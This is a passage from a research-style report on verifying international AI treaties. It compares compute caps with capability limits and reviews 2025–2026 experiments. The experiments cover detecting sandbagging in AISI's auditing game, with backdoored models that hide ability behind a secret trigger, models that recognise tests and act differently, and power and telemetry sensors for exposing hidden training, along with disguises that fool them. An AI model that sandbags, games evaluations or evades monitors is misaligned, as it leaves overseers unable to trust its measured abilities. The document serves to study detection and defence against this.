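Training needs constant exchange of data between chips, so slow connections between sites have so far made it awkward to split training across them. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce this traffic. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. A competent state might evade the providers' checks, and a lower size limit would mean inspecting many more places.

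Distillation offers a cheaper way around a cap. A developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to produce text or worked solutions and trains a smaller model, the student, on them. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens and a student with 20 billion parameters trains on them:

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Training the student takes a fiftieth of the compute used to train the teacher. Generating the student's training text with the teacher takes another 8 × 10²³ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, but a treaty that counts only training compute would exclude it.

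The student may learn much of what the teacher can do but generally stays below its level, so distillation mainly spreads existing abilities. That is still a serious gap if the treaty is meant to keep a particular ability out of a country. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that several US agencies help companies stop foreign developers from distilling American models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as another way around thresholds.

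The formula C ≈ 6ND also misses some computation because it describes one pass through a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the attempts that went well. If the example model produced 5 trillion tokens of attempts and was trained on all of them, generating them would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on them would take 6 × 10²⁴. The model's total would rise from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a treaty that counted only the first pass would miss 40% of it. Drafters can fix this by defining training to include reinforcement learning, as Scher and colleagues do.

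They cannot as easily address the compute used to run a model. Many models do better on hard problems when they reason at length before answering. At two operations per parameter per token, 10 million tokens of reasoning from the example model would take 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one chip at the speed above could perform in under three hours. A training cap does not restrict this. Barnett writes that if long reasoning made a permitted model dangerous, governments might have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them. He adds that the most demanding uses may need large clusters, which the verifier would already be monitoring.

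### Problems with limiting capability directly

A capability limit avoids most of these objections. If the treaty forbids models that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, the ban applies regardless of how much compute the developer used, where the model was trained, or on what data. A harmless large model would also remain legal, whereas a compute cap needs exceptions for such models. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's technical staff grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, among other things.

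A model has to exist before it can be tested, so the verifier learns of a breach only after it has happened. If the breach involved a dangerous chemical, inspectors could then watch the owner destroy the stock, but Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads copies of the model across many chips and saves intermediate versions, so an owner can keep one copy and destroy all the others in front of inspectors. Even secure records of the training might not help, because the owner physically holds the hardware and might extract a copy without the log recording it.

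Evaluators could test unfinished versions during training. In the 69-day example, if they tested every two weeks, up to a fifth of the training would take place between tests. That is much better than testing only at the end, but the parties would have to choose a safety margin without knowing how fast the ability would appear.

Capability tests also become less reliable as their questions leak. Companies that compete for customers benefit when leaked questions raise their scores, but a state under a capability limit benefits from a low score and could use leaked questions to train its model to fail them.

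An evaluation result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Scher and colleagues point out that someone might discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it much better at a critical task. An institute that had cleared the model might then have to withdraw its clearance.

The parties would also have to agree on what a score means. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, summarises the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that passing a test for a dangerous ability does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous, although failing one probably means it is safe in that respect. For example, a model may be able to answer biology exam questions but not help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would start with evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts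 can do the dangerous task with the model's help, and design practical tests from there.

This argument assumes an honest test, and a low score is much less reassuring when the owner may have made the model fail on purpose. Other researchers in the same review, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would require the developer to prove that a model is safe, though they concede that nobody can yet provide the fullest form of that proof. The UK's AISI has written that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

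Even a good capability test can give inconclusive results near the limit. Suppose the limit is 50% on 100 tasks and a model completes 56. Given sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 46% to 66%, so the result does not establish with 95% confidence that the model is over the limit. Narrowing the margin to three points either way would take more than a thousand tasks. The parties would also have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the effort put into elicitation, all of which affect the score. Parties to a compute cap can also dispute definitions, but two engineers with the same honest records should calculate nearly the same number.

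### The terms of two proposals

Scholefield and colleagues ended their March 2025 review by proposing a "conditional" treaty, which is a hybrid. The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is close to a pure compute cap. Both groups want the United States and China to take part, but no government backs either proposal.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
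| Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP for new training; 10²³ for further training of existing models; approval and monitoring from 10²² | No figure; AI institutes set the threshold and decide how to calculate it |
| Above the threshold | Training is illegal, apart from approved exceptions | Training may continue if the institutes accept the risk |
| Purpose of model tests | To show whether the thresholds need changing | To decide whether development may continue |
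| Who runs the tests | The treaty's own technical body | AI institutes or other public bodies, with access to at least some of the model's internals |
| Checks on hardware | All clusters above 16 H100s in declared, monitored buildings | Reports on chip sales and cloud customers, remote monitoring and inspections |

Scher and colleagues' limits are low. They estimated that 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. At the speed in the example, 5,000 chips would reach the 10²⁴ cap in under six days, the 10²³ limit in about 14 hours, and the 10²² monitoring level in under an hour and a half. Quarterly visits to such a data centre would be too infrequent to enforce these limits, which is why the draft provides for continuous monitoring on site.

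The unmonitored clusters fit more comfortably. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume a number format that lets the chips work faster. At the speed used here, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take nearly five years.

The draft also regulates medium-sized runs, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before such a run, the state must give the technical body all the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they check that it uses only techniques from an agreed list. The student model in the distillation example would fall in this range, so the inspectors could see that its training data came from another model. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause.

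An AI institute's evaluators would be useful to that body, though in a supporting role. They could test the models in the monitored band to find out what a model trained with a given amount of compute can now do, and retest old models as people discover better ways to prompt them. The treaty would give them access that institutes now have to negotiate with each developer. But most verification would consist of tracking chips, watching data centres and reading training code, and an institute that had only tested finished models would have little experience of this work.

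Scholefield and colleagues would give institutes much more power. Besides setting the threshold, the institutes would audit models during development, at intervals they approve. They could also require the developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that work on the model paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

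This would turn an institute's technical opinion into a decision that could halt another country's most valuable project. Scholefield and colleagues also expect that institutes would have to recognise one another's results, because an institute may be able to examine a model's internals only if the developer is in its own country. CAISI and a Chinese institute would then have to accept each other's word that their countries' models are safe, which is a lot to ask of bodies that serve their own governments. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

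One advantage of the conditional treaty, however, is that crossing its compute threshold leads to an audit instead of a ban, so the parties can set the threshold low and tolerate some mistakes. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer loses time and has to disclose some information. But a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold never triggers an audit, and neither does a large run that the state keeps secret. The conditional treaty therefore still needs the compute accounting that a cap needs, and decisions under it depend on tests whose meaning the parties may dispute. It suits states that trust each other's institutes and disagree mainly about how dangerous the models are.

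IFP's August 2026 report on automated AI research proposes setting thresholds on activities instead. The US government would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and a company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move its computing and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing models. If states turned such a rule into a treaty, the verifier would need to know how a company divides its computing between these purposes, which neither a total in FLOP nor a test score shows. The report's recommendations would give AI institutes a part in verification beyond testing models. It recommends that CAISI lead a consortium with industry to build verification technology, and that countries with AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

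### Revising a cap

The compute needed for a given capability falls over time, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use compute thresholds and include the caveat that the parties would have to revise them. Miotti and Wasil suggested a meeting at least once a year in Geneva, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler thought revisions might be necessary every couple of months.

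The estimates of algorithmic progress show why these suggestions differ. Suppose the parties want the cap to stay within a factor of two of the compute needed to reach the capability they meant to limit. If that compute falls threefold a year, they have to revise the cap about every seven and a half months, and if it falls 60-fold a year, about every two months.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a fast and a slow procedure for revision. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. The slow procedure is a review conference for the whole treaty every three years. Between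 conferences, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold even at the slow rate. Nearly all useful revisions would therefore have to go through the fast procedure and avoid a veto by either country.

Evaluations could supply the evidence for revising a compute cap. If models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scored 40% on an agreed set of tests last year, and models trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP reach the same score this year, evaluators could recommend cutting the cap to about a third of its current level. AI institutes could do this without searching for hidden data centres or judging whether any one model is acceptable. But they would see only declared models, so their figures would not reflect a secret method that greatly reduced the compute needed for training.

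Lowering a cap also makes it harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop to about five chips after one year and one or two after two years. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment. Inspectors may have no way to find a violation involving only a few chips.

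Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research that would make training cheaper or easier to spread across sites. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, argues that governments need some such restrictions to hold AI development back for more than a few months. Compliance with these restrictions would also have to be verified, and the draft proposes interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. This is easier because fairly few people could advance the field. However, tracking people will show much less if AI systems can do the research themselves.

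Growing computing power would strain an agreement even if algorithms did not improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers in which the stock of compute keeps growing. As it grows, a state that secretly breaks the pause can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. The 69-day run in the example would take about 35 days with twice the computing power. In one worked case, both sides have reason to cooperate until month 18.9 of the pause. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the assumptions Gan chose for the example, but the calculation suggests cheaper verification could make an agreement last longer.

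## Experiments on capability tests when results are deliberately lowered

A state benefits from low scores if it is under a capability limit, or if it wants to keep a compute cap loose and the parties use test results to decide when to tighten it. A low score may mean that the model is weak, that the testers' elicitation was weak, or that the model was sandbagging, either of its own accord or because its developer arranged it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026, many of them by AI institutes, tested how well anyone can tell these explanations apart.

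### How much better elicitation raises scores

In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores rise when models can work on each task for longer. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, and gave them more tokens per attempt than testers usually allow. The models could submit many answers to each task, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was correct.

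| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
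| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Even so, a gain of this size could change the outcome of a treaty case. If the limit is half of an agreed set of tasks, a model that completes 45% of them with the usual number of tokens could exceed the limit by completing 57% with more tokens.

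Hacking tasks are more worrying for a verifier. Ten models attempted 71 such tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the success rates of all ten were still rising at 50 million. The study counted a success rate as rising if it gained at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. The scores therefore give only a lower limit on what the models can do, whereas a verifier needs an upper limit.

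Newer models generally did better with large token budgets than older ones did. If the parties fixed the token budget when they signed the treaty, its tests would probably understate the capabilities of each new generation of models by more than the last.

Letting models answer repeatedly raised success on all five benchmarks in the table, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so a test without feedback may understate the danger. However, the scoring gives credit if any one of the answers is correct, and McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

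Instructions and tools can matter even more than tokens. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which the 2024 model Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in 2024 that better elicitation raised scores on some tasks much more than switching to a newer version of the model did.

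If more effort raises a score, the earlier score was too low, but if the score stays the same, the model may be weak or the testers may have tried the wrong kind of effort. In the Network's third joint testing exercise, one of the two models in the hacking tests ran out of tokens on about 81% of the difficult tasks it failed (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Running out of tokens can be a sign of weak elicitation, but this model had been repeating approaches that did not work, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly changed its success rate.

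The same exercise also found faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or services that did not respond, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task the instructions named a file that did not exist, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Capable models could have worked around many of these problems, but a state accused of sandbagging could fairly ask the verifier to rule them out first.

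### AISI's auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice deliberate underperformance. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI split into two teams of three or four people. The red team modified openly available models to produce five for the contest. Two of these, Cedar and Oak, hid some of their ability during tests, while the other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign. The blue team had to work out which models were hiding ability.

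The red team could prove that Cedar and Oak had the missing ability, because a secret trigger restored it. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking tasks. Baobab and Maple had strange but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, so the blue team could not treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging. The blue team also had a small model that it knew to be benign, for comparison.

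In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could study the models' outputs and internal activity but not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It correctly suspected Oak, but it also put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models. It missed that Cedar was sandbagging, and wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed.

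In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and was allowed to train the models further. It now judged two of the five models correctly, catching Cedar and clearing Maple. It still wrongly suspected Baobab and Yew, and it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak.

The team therefore detected one of the two sandbagging models in both phases, and falsely accused all three benign models in the first phase and two of the three in the second. It accused a larger share of the benign models than of the sandbagging ones, so at face value an accusation was weak evidence of innocence. Five models are too few to estimate detection or false-alarm rates, and Taylor and colleagues think the rules of the game probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence. But a government accused on evidence like this could easily defend itself.

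The three kinds of method gave quite different results, some of which the researchers obtained only after the game:

| Method | Cedar (hid ability on many tests) | Oak (hid ability on one test) | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box: reading outputs and changing instructions | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures; an 8-point rise with different instructions | Many false alarms |
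| White-box: detectors reading internal activity | Clear signs of deception on many tests | No useful signal | False alarms, partly from harmless habits |
| Further training on one correct example | Full ability restored | A rise of about 35 points, found only after the game | Some rises, including 10 points for Baobab on science questions |

Black-box methods failed against Cedar because its wrong answers looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. The blue team tried many different instructions in the hope that only a sandbagger would improve sharply, but benign models often improved as much, sometimes in response to instructions unrelated to the task. Black-box testing may still catch careless sandbagging, since it had worked better in a practice game against simpler models. In that game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused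 no benign model.

The white-box detectors were probes, simple classifiers that the blue team trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was being honest. They classified Cedar correctly, but the team did not trust them enough to act on the result. Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. These results are much less encouraging than the 95–99% detection rate that Seth and Sankarapu cite for similar detectors, even though the red team was not allowed to train its models against white-box methods, a restriction that a state would not face.

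After the game, the researchers also added random noise to the models to see if this would disrupt whatever was holding back their performance. The best score with noise was on average about 9% higher than the original score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and about 4% higher where it was not. The ranges of these increases overlapped too much for the method to establish whether a model was sandbagging on a given task.

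Further training worked best. The blue team trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Training Cedar on a single example from a science test raised its score on the hacking tasks by 17 points. Training brought out Oak's hidden ability only when the example came from the hacking test itself. The blue team did not have time to try that, so it trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking, and wrongly concluded that the model was probably benign.

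Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train models on examples from the test before measuring their capabilities, without first checking whether the models are sandbagging. This would suit an institute that only wants to know how dangerous a model is, and it would help a verifier decide whether a model exceeds a capability limit. A higher score after training would not prove that a state had cheated, because models that were not sandbagging also improve with training.

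The state could also argue that the testers had taught its model the forbidden skill. This happened in one of the game's tests, in which the models played noughts and crosses against a program that always responded to the same moves in the same way. After training on a single successful game, most of the models, including benign ones, scored close to 100%, because they needed only to repeat the moves they had seen. Even Oak's improvement is hard to interpret, because training raised its hacking score by about 35 points while the secret trigger raised it by only 13. The parties would have to agree beforehand how much training a test may include, and whether an ability that appears only after training counts as the model's own.

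### Signs of hidden knowledge

A multiple-choice test can sometimes expose underperformance without access to the model's internals. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from clinical psychology, where doctors use such tests to identify patients who exaggerate memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 15 or lower would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so it suggests the test-taker recognises the right answers and avoids them. A weak model or poor elicitation would rarely produce such a result.

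The method catches only those who underperform too much. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports a pilot in which small models told to underperform did not score below chance, although the researchers had expected them to. One of them, Llama-3-8B, mostly chose its answers by their position in the list. That pattern is itself a possible clue, but according to the study, a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weak one.

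Another way to rule out lack of ability is to use questions that the model has already answered correctly. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model first answers ordinary questions with no mention of danger. The researchers then repeat the questions it got right, but label them as part of a test of dangerous capabilities. If the model now fails, the label is the likely cause. Ordinary variation between attempts could still cause a few failures, so the researchers would also need to repeat the questions without the label. This design could work well against a model that sandbags of its own accord. However, a state that had arranged the underperformance could make it apply to both rounds, leaving the verifier with no correct answers to start from.

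### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only during the test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Berglund and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models, when asked, could classify conversation transcripts as tests or real use with accuracy well above chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this ability grows with model size.

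It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism* describes work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who inserted or removed passages about being tested in a model's written reasoning and found that this changed how often the model took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes with openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. The two studies could both be right, since they measured different kinds of behaviour in different models. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, which would help to explain why a model could recognise a test without acting on it.

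Most of this research concerns safety, for example whether a model refuses harmful requests or acts deceptively, and it does not show that models score lower on capability tests when they recognise that they are being tested. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is more relevant, and reports that models underperformed more when adversarial prompts strengthened their awareness of being tested. This finding shows that such prompts can cause underperformance, but not how often it happens in an ordinary evaluation. The paper also suggests that tests with structured answers, such as working computer code, may be more reliable than multiple-choice questions.

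Testers also cannot rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance the Network completed in July, tells evaluators to report any such remarks alongside their results. It adds that the absence of remarks does not show that the model was unaware, and that measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem. Evaluators can respond by reaching no finding. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

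*A Calibrated Instrument* also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A verifier would need white-box access to do the same.

A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when the state is honest but the model deliberately underperforms. A dishonest state does not need the model to have this ability, because it knows when the inspectors are coming and can change the model's instructions or settings before they arrive. If the parties use the sealed test environment described earlier, the state will also have inspected the test program in advance.

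### Do different institutes get the same result?

A treaty finding has to be reproducible. If one state's experts find a breach, other experts who test the same model should find it too. The Network has run three joint exercises relevant to reproducibility.

In the first exercise, in late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's, although all three used the same general method. The teams compared their code and the model's outputs and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the answers and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

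On a reading test, the three institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. It scored 73.3 with the UK's instructions, 77.5 with Singapore's and 82.7 with the US's. The US had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions. If a treaty had set a limit of 80 on this test, the US would have found a breach and the other two would not, even though no one had made a mistake or acted in bad faith.

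Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise on how the language of a test affects the results and how AI graders compare with human ones. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented it in Paris in February 2025. The third exercise extended this work to agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The European Commission announced its first results in July 2025 in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

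In the hacking part of the third exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on two sets of tasks. They agreed on a common starting set-up, with ten attempts at each task, and then each varied different settings. Seah and colleagues focused on how these settings affected the results, so the exercise provides less evidence than the first about whether three teams would independently reach the same score.

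A single attempt at a task can give a misleading result. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model passed some attempts and failed others on 45 tasks, and the other model did so on 39. Two inspectors who gave each model one attempt per task could in principle disagree about roughly half the tasks, though their overall pass rates would probably be much closer. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

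The testers also raised the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, from 0.55 to 1.15. One model's average score on the easier tasks fell by about 39%, while the other model was much less sensitive. Changing the instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect.

Institutes can probably fix most of these problems by agreeing on their code, settings and marking rules before they start. But a fixed procedure makes good elicitation harder. NAAIMES advises evaluators to mark every model the same way but to adapt the instructions when they want to see a model's best performance. A treaty could fix the marking and set a minimum amount of effort, then let each side's testers improve the instructions. The testers would have to record what they tried so that the other side could repeat the successful attempt. NAAIMES already asks evaluators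 to keep such records, and to use one set of questions for adjusting their methods and another for the final score.

Other parts of the guidance assume that the developer is honest. For example, to check that a model is running properly, NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations. If a state underreported its model's scores and also supplied a model that underperformed, the early results would match the reported scores. The guidance leaves agentic tests, such as hacking exercises, for later, and AISI says the Network's next round of work will focus particularly on agentic capabilities.

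Reproducibility also does not guarantee accuracy. Ten institutes that ran the same test on Cedar would probably all have got the same low score.

### A state that chooses which model to hand over

The sandbagging experiments mostly used models that researchers had built for the purpose, because testers can check a detection method only if somebody knows the right answer. But Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to restore to full ability than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals. If a model had to reason about when to underperform, its reasoning might reveal the sandbagging, or it might adapt to the testers' methods and become harder to catch.

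The game also included too few models to measure error rates reliably. Even if the blue team had correctly classified all ten models in the practice and final games, the calculation used earlier for the 60 failed break-ins would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 26%.

The two teams were roughly equal in size, and the blue team had the models' full weights. A state could assign hundreds of engineers to sandbagging for years and limit what the inspectors could examine. It could also hand over a weaker model instead of sandbagging and keep its best one elsewhere. None of these experiments tested that kind of substitution. Reading the weaker model's internal activity would reveal no deception about its ability, and further training would bring out only what that model could do.

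A verifier might suspect sandbagging if a model performed much worse than its size or declared training compute would suggest. Yew shows the risk of relying on this. The red team made Yew by copying the blue team's small reference model and altering the copy only to make it look larger. The blue team expected better performance from a model of that apparent size, and put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%.

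## Experiments on detecting undeclared training

A state that hands inspectors a weak model and keeps a strong one must have trained the strong one somewhere. If it used a declared data centre, the verifier can look for the training there. The state might have declared that its chips were used for inference, meaning answering users' requests, while some of them trained a forbidden model. In 2026 several groups tested whether sensors can expose this without the verifier having to trust the data centre's operator. Others worked on repeating parts of a declared training run to prove that it is genuine.

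### The rhythm of a training run

A large training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. All the chips first calculate at high power, each on its own share of the data. They then use less power while they exchange results so that every chip can make the same adjustment to the model. The data centre's power draw therefore rises and falls about once a second. In published measurements, the calculating phase takes up 55–80% of each step, and power drops by around 30% during the exchange. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests constantly join and leave the queue.

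*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a verifier could find this beat with a single meter on a data centre's power supply. Operators keep facility-wide measurements private, so the paper used simulated recordings. In half of them, one large training run took up 90% of the peak power available for AI work, and in the other half inference did. Every recording also had four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background.

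A simple search for a steady beat identified 98% of the five-minute training recordings when the beat stayed steady, but only 59% when the simulated rate wandered by about 0.1 beats a second. Real runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested. A second technique, borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research, follows a faint tone as its pitch changes. It cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces, measures how far each frequency stands out in each piece, and looks for the strongest path through them, with a penalty for sudden jumps in frequency. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of the inference recordings, this technique identified at least 96% of the training recordings, even when the rate wandered widely.

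The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, because it blends the peaks and troughs of a one-second cycle. A verifier could fit such a meter to an existing building without having to trust any chip or software inside.

### Hiding from the meter

An operator who knows about the meter can try to break up the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of doing this across 46 settings, and still caught at least 95% of recordings in 43 of the 46 settings. Only one method, varying the amount of work in each step, hid most of the five-minute recordings.

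A large training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier gets many chances to catch it. However, it cannot simply wait for the first alarm. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, and with a false-alarm rate of 1% the chance of at least one false alarm in a day, if the recordings are independent, is:

1 − 0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 94%

The researchers instead accumulated evidence over time. For each recording, they calculated p, the share of training-free recordings that look at least as much like training as that recording does. They converted each p into a factor, 1 ÷ (2√p), and multiplied the factors together. A recording with p = 0.01 multiplies the running product by 5, and an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000, for example after five recordings in a row with p = 0.01.

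For an honest data centre, the chance of reaching 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. This guarantee assumes that the verifier has good examples of honest work and that false alarms do not cluster. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three alarms. Even at this low rate, the expected number of false alarms would rise in proportion to the number of sites watched.

The table shows how the test performed against the two most effective versions of the concealment, with 200 simulated runs of each.

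| Version | Five-minute recordings hidden | Runs caught within an hour | Within six hours | Within a day | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |
| Second | 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

Watching for longer would not catch all of the remaining 13%. In 25 of the 200 runs that used the second version, the evidence did not build up on average, so this test would never flag them. Those runs avoided detection because of the rate at which their steps repeated.

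Hiding the training takes extra compute because the model learns less from the same amount of calculation, although neither version slows the chips down. To make a secret model as good as one trained openly with 10²⁵ FLOP, a state using the second version would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the gap in its compute accounts larger and easier to notice. Careful tuning cut the extra compute from 93% to 81%. These figures come from training a model with 30 million parameters, nearly 7,000 times smaller than the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, and nobody has measured the extra compute at full scale.

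Lawful work can also cause false alarms, because the technique detects a regular rhythm but does not identify its cause. Some data centres devote a group of chips to reading users' prompts, and others process large batches of text overnight. Both can repeat the same cycle of calculation and data transfer. On one real chip, the researchers also found a slower rhythm caused by the chip's own power management. If the treaty allows small training runs, they will produce rhythms too, and the meter does not show which run is over the limit.

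Another difficulty is that an operator may install batteries to smooth the load for the electricity grid, and a large enough battery would flatten the signal completely. The verifier would then need a second meter between the battery and the chips, or one on the battery, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

### Readings from a single chip

Sensors closer to the chips record more detail. A chip working alone does not exchange results with others, so the once-a-second swing in its power draw is faint. Each training step still ends with an update to the model's parameters, and the chip briefly draws less power because the speed of its memory limits this update. Training also takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference.

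In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, such as scientific computing. They used the recordings to train a classifier, which distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models absent from its training data.

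The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. To imitate an operator with a new trick, they tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% for the fourth, which scatters small updates among ordinary inference. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%, although they designed the rule with that disguise in mind. The disguises reduced the operator's training speed by between 28% and 69%.

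*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used data from counters that Nvidia already builds into its chips. These counters record power, temperature, memory use and other quantities once a second, but nothing about the model or its data. The researchers used 1,404 runs on nine types of chip to build a classifier that was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training recordings as training.

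Over five rounds, the researchers invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, they assumed that the operator had stolen the classifier and studied how it worked. The new disguises fooled the existing version up to 94% of the time. After retraining, it detected every disguise in its training examples, but only 43–87% of recordings when the disguise was missing from those examples. This pattern favours the side that moves last, which in a treaty would usually be the state.

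The classifier did better on machines with several chips, because the traffic between chips gave it more information. On machines with up to eight chips, it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training, including disguises it had not seen before. The multi-chip results matter because a run large enough to break a compute cap needs thousands of chips.

The counters have a serious weakness because the operator controls the software that reads them and could report invented numbers or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari write that a verifier would need counters nobody can alter, signed messages from the chip, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. This is less of a problem for a cloud company monitoring its customers, since the company controls the machines. The method may therefore be useful for domestic rules well before it is useful between rival states.

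### Learning what declared work looks like

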